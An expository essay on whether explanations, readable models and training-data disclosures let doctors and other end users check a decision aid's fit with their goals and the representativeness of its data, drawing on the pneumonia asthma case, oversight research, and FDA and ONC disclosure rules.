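# Whether explanations let users check a decision aid's fit with their goals and the representativeness of its training data

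## What users are asked to check, and with what

A decision aid is software that gives a prediction or recommendation, such as a medical risk score or a credit score, to a person who then makes the decision. The end user is that person, such as a doctor or loan officer, not the software's developer or the patient or applicant whom the decision concerns. Hospitals, lenders and lawmakers often expect end users to notice when the software is wrong and overrule it. Some people argue that end users can do this only if they know why the software gives a particular output and what data its developers used to build and test it. Some regulators already require developers to disclose part of this information.

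### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested machine learning on the records of pneumonia patients to estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; guessing gives 0.5.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team still decided against using the networks on patients. Another method in the trial produced plain if-then rules, and one of these rules gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death.

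The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide admissions was dangerous, because a hospital might send home the patients whose good results depended on intensive treatment.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes how the modelling team noticed the rule, thought it odd without needing any medical training, and raised it at the next project meeting. The doctors there worked out where it probably came from. Accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, and a low score for asthmatics was correct for both. The case is good evidence that people can find a flaw by reading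 a model. It is weaker evidence about end users, because the people who found this flaw were building models and had a whole set of rules to read, unlike a doctor looking at one patient's score.

The team could have repaired the asthma problem in the neural network, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care and so looked safe. The team chose logistic regression, which had the same asthma flaw but showed it as a single weight that anyone could change.

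Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer together) + …

Each f can be plotted as a curve or a small heat map. A contribution above zero raises the risk, and each added point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Age, for instance, contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those 85 and over. The formula 1/(1 + e^−sum) converts the sum to a probability, so a sum of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average in the data. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which are harder to read.

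The asthma contribution was again negative. So were those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the rule learner of the 1990s had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more intensive care, but did not confirm it. Deleting or redrawing the term is mechanically simple. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that moves asthmatic patients to average risk, and concedes that one could argue for a higher figure. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training is a worse remedy. Other inputs that go along with asthma (wheezing was one of the 46) could then carry part of the same pattern, where it would be harder to see.

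### Model fit and representativeness

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on who is using the model. Caruana compares the admitting doctor with an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under the care patients actually receive. The insurer should keep the term because it improves the forecasts, but the same model, trained on the same data, puts the doctor's patients at risk.

Model fit here means the match between what a model predicts and relies on and what its user is trying to achieve. Statisticians use the similar phrase "model fitting" differently. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes it as adjusting a model until its predictions come close to the training data. The pneumonia networks fit their training data well in this statistical sense.

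Representativeness, which is separate from fit with the user's goals, is how closely the data used to train and validate a model resemble the cases and conditions in which people use it. The asthma term would still have misled the admitting doctor even if the pneumonia records had been a perfect sample of a hospital's patients. A model may also rely on medically sensible grounds and still do badly on patients unlike those in its data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model built on hospital admissions and then used in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Its risk estimates may be inaccurate for that population as a whole.

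A hospital can check once, before it adopts a model, whether its own patients resemble the training patients. The end user has to check, for each patient, whether the training data included enough similar cases. The pneumonia data covered adults aged 18 to 106, but very few over 95. In the readable model, the risk appears to drop after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues think is probably an artefact of the small numbers. A hospital whose patients closely matched the training data on average would still get a doubtful estimate for a 101-year-old.

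### Training, validation and test data, and how they go out of date

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's internal parameters, a second portion to compare versions of the model and adjust its settings, and test data, which they hold back until the end, to estimate how the finished model performs.

The name of the second portion is ambiguous. Engineers call it the validation set, as does the EU's AI Act (definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page), but in medicine, validation has usually meant testing the finished model. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the confusion through well-known papers, including a 2016 study of diabetic eye disease that used "validation set" for what engineers would call the test set. The FDA avoids the ambiguity by using the term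 "tuning data". A user who wants to know whether a model works on patients like hers needs validation in the medical sense, because data that developers used to tune a model can't provide an independent check on it.

It also matters where the test data came from. An internal test set comes from the same pool as the training data, so it closely resembles that data. External validation uses data from another place or time. Walston and colleagues consider it necessary for finding out whether a model has learned a shortcut, or spurious signal, which is an input pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The pneumonia test set was internal, but even an external one might have missed the asthma problem if the other hospitals also rushed asthmatic patients to intensive care.

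When the data a model meets in use differ from the data behind it, the difference is a distribution shift. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Butler and colleagues set out the standard types, three of which matter most here:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- In label shift the outcome becomes more or less common, while its signs stay the same. Two hospitals see identical symptoms in people with a disease, but the disease is rarer in one of them.
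- In concept shift the relation itself changes, so that the same X now goes with a different Y. A new treatment protocol can do this.

Label shift is easy to underestimate because each patient looks familiar. Suppose a set of symptoms means a 50% chance of disease where 10% of patients have the disease. By Bayes' rule, the same symptoms mean only about a 16% chance where 2% have it. A model that still assumes the old prevalence will raise far too many alarms, and the user can't tell this from the symptoms.

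Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several of these changes usually happen together, and that statistics alone may not show the cause. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The input data there look different, so investigators reweight the data, but performance hardly improves. The model fails because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. A user who compared ages and diagnoses at the two hospitals would not have found this difference.

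The asthma case could fall under either question, and the choice affects where a user would look for the problem. If hospitals had acted on the model, they would have changed how they treated asthmatic patients, and the old link between asthma and survival would no longer have held. This is a concept shift caused by using the model. A note on how the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients might have revealed the problem, but a description of the training data by age, sex and hospital would not have.

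### The materials

Developers can hand users several kinds of material for these checks. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sort explanation methods by the user's question each can answer, while Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, list twelve forms that need no technical knowledge. The kinds that matter for model fit and representativeness are these:

| Material | What it contains | Question it mainly bears on |
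|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input contributed to an output or, for an image, a map of the regions that counted most | Model fit |
| Readable model | The model's own rules, weights or curves | Model fit |
| Similar training examples | Past cases that resemble the current one, often with their outcomes | Representativeness for the case at hand |
| Training data attribution | The training examples that most influenced an output, whether or not they look like the current case | Both |
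| Data description | An account of where the training and validation data came from, whom they cover and what they lack | Representativeness for the population |
| Written rationale | Sentences that state grounds for an output | Model fit |

Data descriptions come in several formats. A datasheet explains how people collected a data set, what it contains, and what it is suitable for. A model card lists a model's intended uses and test results. A fact label condenses the main points to about a page for readers who will not read a technical report.

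The readable model differs from the other entries in the table because the user reads the model that produces the output. Feature attributions and written rationales are usually separate accounts of a model the user cannot inspect, and those accounts can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what produced the output, and even a clear, medically sound rationale can have low faithfulness.

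Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, of the same type, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It had nearly 4,000 inputs, too many to go through one by one, so they showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, and the four largest contributions all came from counts of earlier inpatient stays, 40 in total and 19 in the past year. That is a believable reason but only an association, and Caruana and colleagues leave it to human experts to work out the cause behind such a pattern, as with asthma.

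None of the methods that explain a prediction can establish whether the training data were suitable. Liao and colleagues put users' questions about training data and about performance in separate categories, and answering them requires descriptive information. Occasionally, a readable model does reveal something about its data. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate had such a strange shape that the researchers investigated and found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured". They needed access to the records to discover this.

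### Liking an explanation and finding a flaw with it

A user's perceived ability to check a model consists of her reports that the explanation helped, that she understands the system and that she trusts it. Her demonstrated ability is what she can do, such as predict the model's next output or pick out the cases it gets wrong, and only this ability protects anyone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ties successful error detection to whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her intervention works, and does not include satisfaction with the explanation among these conditions.

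A doctor could believe she understands a model and still miss an error in it. Suppose the screen for an asthmatic patient gives age, fever and low blood pressure as the main reasons for a score. A doctor would find this sensible and might say that she understands the model, even though the asthma term, further down the list, was moving the score in the wrong direction.

Experiments have found such gaps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations were and asked participants to predict the system's outputs. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were only 55% correct, participants predicted its outputs substantially worse, yet 37% still agreed. Across the study, ratings correlated only weakly with successful prediction (r of at most 0.24), although the paper cautions that looking at the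 conditions separately shows this average to be partly misleading.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with no explanation and with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but tell the user nothing useful. The useful ones improved users' scores, though at least one comparison with the no-explanation group was not statistically significant. Users' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey alone would have suggested that empty explanations work as well as useful ones. Users can even rate less faithful explanations more highly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), readers gave the highest helpfulness ratings to explanations generated independently of the language model's reasoning.

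It is less certain how far this applies to doctors or loan officers. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes that researchers should not rely on user ratings without objective measures beside them, but its participants knew neither machine learning nor the subject matter, and it cites evidence that ratings from experts in the task are more informative. It is safer to measure how well users perform the check. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), for example, researchers trained a model on data with some cases thinned out and asked participants to mark the input ranges where it performed poorly. The right answers were the ranges where the model's predictions differed most from those of a model trained on the full data.

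## Why overseers might need the model's reasons

An overseer's job is to stop a model's wrong outputs and let the right ones through. The argument that she needs the model's reasons, and the limits of its data, has four steps:

1. An overseer protects people only if she can reject wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones.
2. A model's average accuracy does not show which of its outputs are wrong.
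3. An overseer who sees only an output can either do the task again herself or defer to the model.
4. If she also knows the grounds for the output and the limits of the data behind the model, she can check the output with less work than redoing the task.

Developers should therefore give overseers both kinds of information.

Suppose a model answers yes or no and gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. If an overseer knows only this figure and overrules 100 outputs at random, she will on average correct 10 errors and create 90 new ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, so she would do better not to overrule the model at all.

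Step 1 follows from the purpose of oversight but is awkward to apply to forecasts. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details, which a model rates as equally unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to say that the loan officer should have followed the model for the borrower who repaid and overruled it for the one who defaulted. Fok and Weld suggest judging the officer's strategy instead. On their account, she should follow the model when she can expect it to do better than she would, given what she knows at the time.

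Step 3 is partly empirical, and it is too strong as stated. In another of their examples, an experienced photographer knows that automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow and switches it off there. She only needs experience of where the camera fails, not an explanation of any particular exposure. Similarly, a user who knows that a model almost never raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check the cases it clears. Step 3 is more convincing for people who are new to a model or who seldom find out how their decisions turned out.

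Step 4 holds only if the information is accurate and people can use it in the time they have. Both are empirical questions, and experiments on deliberately flawed models test the second. The FDA relies on a similar idea when it asks whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

### What else an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight, and information is only one of them. The overseer needs causal power, which means she can change what happens, as she could not with a broken stop button. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. She needs self-control, so she must be alert and able to carry out what she decides. Her intentions must also fit the role, unlike those of a racist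 overseer of university admissions who overrules the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Explanations contribute to an overseer's epistemic access, as do training, expertise in the subject and clear displays. Exhaustion and time pressure reduce that access, as does automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for further evidence. Even a good explanation is of little use to a doctor who has ten seconds to read it or whose hospital ignores her objections.

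Sterz and colleagues also connect these conditions to blame. On their account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So a hospital that wants to hold a doctor responsible for a model's errors has to give her some way to know about them. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as an account of legal liability.

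Someone who both uses and oversees a decision aid may also find that the two roles conflict. For example, a manager may have to invite the best candidates to interview and also watch for unfair rankings. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason not to correct it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, builds on these conditions with a framework that divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. An overseer who monitors a system collects cues until she has enough evidence to act. She can fail because a cue is unavailable or because she misses or misreads it. Explanations can make cues available and help her interpret them. The cues Gaube and colleagues list include signs that the conditions of use differ from the training conditions, so the framework covers both model fit and representativeness. They think explainability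 may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but not that it guarantees understanding or reliable intervention.

The framework also divides the work among several people. A radiologist corrects one patient's report, a developer watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Some problems with representativeness appear only across many cases, so the radiologist has little chance of seeing them.

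### Why the overseer must bring knowledge of her own

Even with enough time and authority, an overseer may not be able to find an error by reading an explanation, because the explanation comes from the same model that made the error. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned this difficulty into a formal result. They distinguish three things that a person might understand about a case X:

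- The task's true boundary, f(X), separates the cases that really belong to one category from those that belong to another. It gives the correct answer, Y.
- The model's boundary, g(X), is where the model draws that line. It gives the model's answer.
- The model's error, z(X), is 1 where f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 everywhere else.

A person has her own approximation of each. She also brings knowledge of the task, H. For prostate cancer, H might include where the prostate is on a scan and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. Explanation methods compute an explanation, E, from the model alone.

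If a person can't see the model's answer, an explanation can help her predict it, because the explanation contains information about the model's predictions. Once she can see the answer, the explanation can't help her judge what the correct answer is or whether the model is wrong unless she has some knowledge of the task. For a given case and model, the explanation would be the same whichever answer was correct. Someone with no knowledge of the task can do no better than follow the model, so the two together cannot outperform the model alone.

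The proof assumes that the model has already used all the information it contains to produce its answer, so an explanation cannot add anything that would improve that answer. It also assumes that people process information rationally, so its result is an upper limit on what explanations could achieve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with an alien who understands no human language and has to check a model that sorts texts by topic. The alien might see two articles that the model has labelled "sport", both with the word "basketball" highlighted as the main reason. One is a match report, and the other is about a shoe company's profits and belongs under business. The alien can learn that this string of characters pushes the model towards "sport" and use that to predict later labels. But the label and the reason are the same for both articles, so the alien can't tell which label is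 wrong. A human reader can see at once that the second article is about business.

If the alien now learns that, in past tests, the model was right only 30% of the time when "basketball" was the main reason and "profits" also appeared in the text, it can mark the second label as doubtful without understanding the article. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations. It helps because it comes from comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, and not from the model alone. Data descriptions also contain information from outside the model, such as how many patients over 95 the developers had, and the proof does not limit what a user can learn from them.

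A person's knowledge can concern relevance (whether the model should use an input at all) or mechanism (whether the input should push the answer in the direction it does). In the pneumonia project, asthma was plainly relevant, but the direction of its effect looked odd.

Such knowledge can also mislead. In a set of real and fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word did help identify fakes, though most people would call it irrelevant. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a visit are less likely to mention details such as a particular street. An overseer who rejected outputs because they relied on "Chicago" would have rejected some correct answers.

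Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw an invented model prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. They agreed with the model 54% of the time when the features had their real names, and 71% of the time when the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B" so that participants had little knowledge to apply.

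The explanation itself had a smaller effect. Seventy of the participants who saw the real names thought education mattered more than age and expected income to rise with both. When the prediction matched what they expected, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. An unexpected reason therefore made them somewhat more suspicious. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether this would have helped them catch errors.

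### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Knowledge of the task is of limited use if applying it takes as long as doing the task unaided. Fok and Weld claim that, for a single decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer with little enough effort to be worthwhile. In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the model just answers "yes", she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can trace it quickly, and she needs to solve the maze only when the path runs into a wall. This check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute it, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there is no valid one.

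A small change to the question can remove the benefit of showing a user a path through a maze. If the user has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them saves little work, since the user would still have to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to every exit would help, but they had not tested this.

Even a poor model can be useful if its answers are easy to verify. In one hypothetical example, a person labels images correctly 80% of the time and a model only 10%. If she always recognises the model's correct answers and labels the rest of the images herself, her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, which is better than either could do alone.

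Few explanations of decision aids let a person check the answer the way a path drawn through a maze does. A list of influential inputs describes how the model reached its answer, but the answer can be wrong even when every input on the list is sensible. A model can also give the right answer for bad reasons, so a person who rejects an answer because of its reasons may discard a correct one, and still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

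Fok and Weld compare this claim with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the model's answer, and in all five, people and model together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they had also done so when people saw just the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits the claim well. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The five results where people could verify the answer also came from mazes and question answering rather than medicine or lending.

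A check of model fit rarely verifies an answer in this sense. A doctor who reads the grounds for a mortality score can't confirm the score, because nobody yet knows whether the patient will die. She may occasionally find a flaw serious enough to reject the output, as when a diagnosis of lung cancer is based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that this happens but consider it rare. They also limit their claim to single decisions, and say that faithful explanations may well help people audit a model or judge whether it will work elsewhere. The asthma rule was discovered in such an audit, so it doesn't contradict their claim.

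Checking representativeness can help with a single decision, even though it does not verify the answer either. A doctor who learns that the pneumonia data included very few people over 95 has a reason to rely less on the score of her 101-year-old patient. Fok and Weld accept that people can outperform the model by adjusting their reliance to the features of the case. If they are right, a doctor deciding about one patient may gain more from knowing the limits of the data than from reading the model's reasons.

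### Testing instead of explaining

Some critics think hospitals should stop asking for reasons and insist on better testing. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine already accepts a good deal of opacity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. To justify a recommendation fully, an expert would have to show how it follows from knowledge of causes and from principles about what to do. London thinks medical knowledge is often too incomplete for this, and in those cases he gives more weight to evidence that a method is accurate than to an explanation of how it works.

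Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar view because of weaknesses in explanation methods. They argue that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct route to safe models. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that explanations may even do harm, because the black box still makes the prediction and doctors who read a separate account of it may gain only a false impression of understanding it.

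A trial can measure whether patients do better, which matters most, and a hospital can reject a failing model before it affects anyone there. This protection does not depend on a tired doctor noticing a problem. Testers also compare the model's answers with the correct ones, which gives them the information that an explanation lacks, according to Chen and colleagues' proof.

The main reply is that a test covers only the conditions under which it was run. Tests on the pneumonia records, for example, could not show what would happen if hospitals began sending asthmatic patients home. Treatments, equipment and patients also change after a test. And a test result is an average, so the overseer still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Gaube and colleagues present human oversight as a way to handle the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

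Testing can catch some of these problems. A trial in which doctors acted on the pneumonia model's scores could have exposed the asthma problem, although patients might have died during the trial. Continued monitoring can detect later changes, but only after a delay. Explanations may also miss problems that tests miss. In Butler and colleagues' hypothetical sepsis example, where monitors at the second hospital gave different readings, a list of influential inputs might have looked normal.

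This reply supports disclosing the data more strongly than disclosing the model's reasons. A doctor who relies on a validation study needs to know which patients it included to decide whether its result applies to her own patient. Critics of explanation have no reason to object to giving her that information.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make doctors and models more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people did better with explanations than with the model's answers alone. But the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people, so the explanations may simply have persuaded people to follow the model.

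How much of the decision a person still makes also matters. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Readable models and Green's objection

Much of this debate assumes that the most accurate models are unreadable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models from the start, and that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Her proposed rule, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises it, would bar black boxes from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless someone proved that no readable model has similar accuracy.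 The rule would probably exclude nearly all black boxes from such decisions.

The pneumonia data support her, since the readable model was slightly more accurate than random forests. It is less clear that readable models can do as well with images or genetic data. Babic and colleagues note that many people believe black boxes perform better there.

Users of a readable model still need to know the task well enough to find the model's errors, and they can't confirm a prediction about a patient by reading a curve. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which readable models and separate explanations led to no significant difference in the quality of people's decisions. Rudin's case is stronger for audits, where developers or hospital reviewers have time to examine a whole model before anyone relies on it.

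Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can do the overseer's job. He concludes that most of the evidence shows people failing to provide the protection against errors and bias that policymakers expect. He also thinks that requiring oversight does harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage algorithms cause. Gaube and colleagues share the concern that individual overseers end up as scapegoats. Sterz and colleagues report that critics find it ironic that institutions often adopt a system in the hope that it will outdo human experts, then ask the same experts to correct it.

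If Green is right, disclosure could add to the problem, because an overseer who received the model's reasons looks more to blame for missing an error. Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic and cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' mistakes, although they describe the research overall as mixed. According to their summary, Green proposes that institutions produce evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so. For a decision aid, that would mean showing that doctors who receive the reasons and the data description reject more wrong outputs than doctors who don't, without also rejecting more correct ones.

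## What regulators require developers to disclose

Regulators who require developers to describe their data to doctors must think doctors can use the description, so disclosure rules show what regulators assume users can check. Those assumptions differ between the United States and the EU, and one American agency withdrew its requirements in October 2026.

### The FDA's test of independent review

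In the United States, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports doctors and other health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January 2026, explains how it interprets the law's four conditions. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

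1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace her judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting her review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

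Under the first condition, software that reads X-rays remains a device no matter how well its developer explains it. The fourth condition matters mainly for software that works from medical records.

The fourth condition in effect relies on an informed doctor, rather than the regulator, to catch errors. If she can follow the basis for a recommendation, she can treat it like advice in a textbook and may catch an error before it harms a patient. If she can't, the FDA wants to oversee the software as a device.

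To meet the condition, FDA recommends that developers give the doctor six kinds of information, in plain language:

- **Intended use:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant, and how good it has to be.
- **Method:** the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning.
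- **Data:** enough detail for the doctor to assess whether the data represent her own patients, for example by disease, collection site, sex and ethnicity, and whether the developer kept development and validation data separate.
- **Validation results:** how the software did in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable.
- **The patient at hand:** the relevant facts about this patient, along with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in her record.

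The first five are the same for every patient, so a hospital could study them once. The last changes from case to case, so a doctor could use it to see when a score is based on an incomplete record, which she couldn't learn from a general description of the model.

### What counts as enough

One hypothetical example in the guidance covers both model fit and representativeness. A program reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and gives doctors a summary of its performance. The label also states the program's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its outputs. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence.

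FDA would still treat this program as a device, for three reasons. The doctor isn't told clearly enough which information the program takes from the record. She doesn't know how the 100,000 cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups (most could have come from one site), or whether the developer validated the program on separate data, so she can't judge whether the results would apply elsewhere. She also can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendations.

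Two examples about drug choice set a different standard. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program passes the fourth condition because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

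The cancer program lets the doctor read a matching study and decide whether it supports the drug, which comes close to the kind of verification that Fok and Weld think makes explanations useful. If the mammogram program had listed its key variables, she could have noticed an odd one, but she could not have confirmed the recommendation. The FDA calls both of these independent review, although the list is a much weaker check.

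In another example that passes, a program suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step counts. It shows the patient's average step count beside those of people in its database with similar age, disease severity and demographics. It also notes limitations, such as days with no step data. A doctor could use this display to check how well the database represents a particular patient, whereas a table of the database's overall composition would leave the doctor to work out whether it included anyone similar.

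These recommendations would not necessarily expose the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, because none of them specifically covers how hospitals treated the patients in the data.

FDA asks developers to present the information so that doctors can use it without being overloaded, with the details that matter most for the decision first and the rest available on request. But its recommendations include no test of whether an explanation reflects how the software reached its output, and a language model can write a clear account of "key variables" for almost any recommendation.

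### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance is not binding. FDA describes it as the agency's current thinking and uses "should" for recommendations. The four conditions are law, but a developer may meet the fourth without following the guidance, provided doctors can still review the basis for the software's recommendations.

The legal condition also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It does not set a minimum for how many errors doctors must catch. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the condition, but does not specify what users must achieve in it.

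The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the fourth condition whatever its developer discloses, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or fail to act because they received no alert. The agency says this bias grows when people have no time to consider other information.

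A program that searches records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. A program that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating is also a device, though it fails the other three conditions as well. Both programs are allowed, but the FDA regulates them instead of leaving the doctor to find their faults.

The FDA has held this position for some time. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the agency moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth in 2026. The move makes it clearer that urgency matters because it prevents review. Covington also points out that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

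That gap affects a lot of ordinary work. A doctor may have days to decide how to follow up a mammogram but look at the screen for less than a minute because other patients are waiting. In the examples that pass, the FDA assumes the intended user will have enough time and training, but that depends on her hospital, which the software's developer does not control.

### HTI-1 and its source attributes

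A second American rule required disclosure whether or not the software was a medical device. ONC, the federal health information technology office, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that healthcare providers must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Developers who want to sell to hospitals therefore have a strong reason to comply.

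From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) required certified software that came with a predictive decision-support tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, called source attributes. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog essay, summarises them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performs, and how its developer validated it and would maintain and monitor it.

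Developers had to write these descriptions in plain language. Users could see them directly on the screen, by clicking through to further detail, or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association. The agency called these the "AI model card" requirements, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes.

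Several attributes concerned representativeness. Developers had to state which patients the training data included and excluded, how well the data represented demographic groups, and how relevant the data were to the tool's intended setting. Stating relevance required judgement as well as description. For example, a developer who had trained a model on hospital inpatients and sold it to general practices would have had to explain why the data suited general practice.

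The developer could judge the data's relevance only for the kind of setting it had in mind, not for each customer. If it stated that the data were relevant to adult inpatients, a particular hospital still could not tell whether its monitors gave the same readings as those used to collect the data. A mismatch of this kind caused the failure in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example. HTI-1 also allowed developers to mark some attributes, including external validation, as unavailable, so that users would at least know they had no such evidence.

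The source attributes described a tool as a whole but did not explain particular outputs. A doctor could use them to question whether a readmission score suited her hospital, but not to find out why one patient had scored 93%. HTI-1 therefore helped users check representativeness more than model fit. Unlike the FDA's exemption, it applied whether or not the user had time to read anything. A nurse answering a sepsis alert had a right to the same information as a committee choosing software, though the committee was far more likely to be able to use it.

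### HTI-5 and the case for removal

ONC proposed abolishing the source attributes in December 2025 and did so in its HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source attribute, both for predictive tools and for tools based on published evidence. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

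ONC's general argument for the rule, set out in the final rule's text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for what healthcare providers need, and that easier market entry will give providers more choice. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so it does not show what the source attributes cost.

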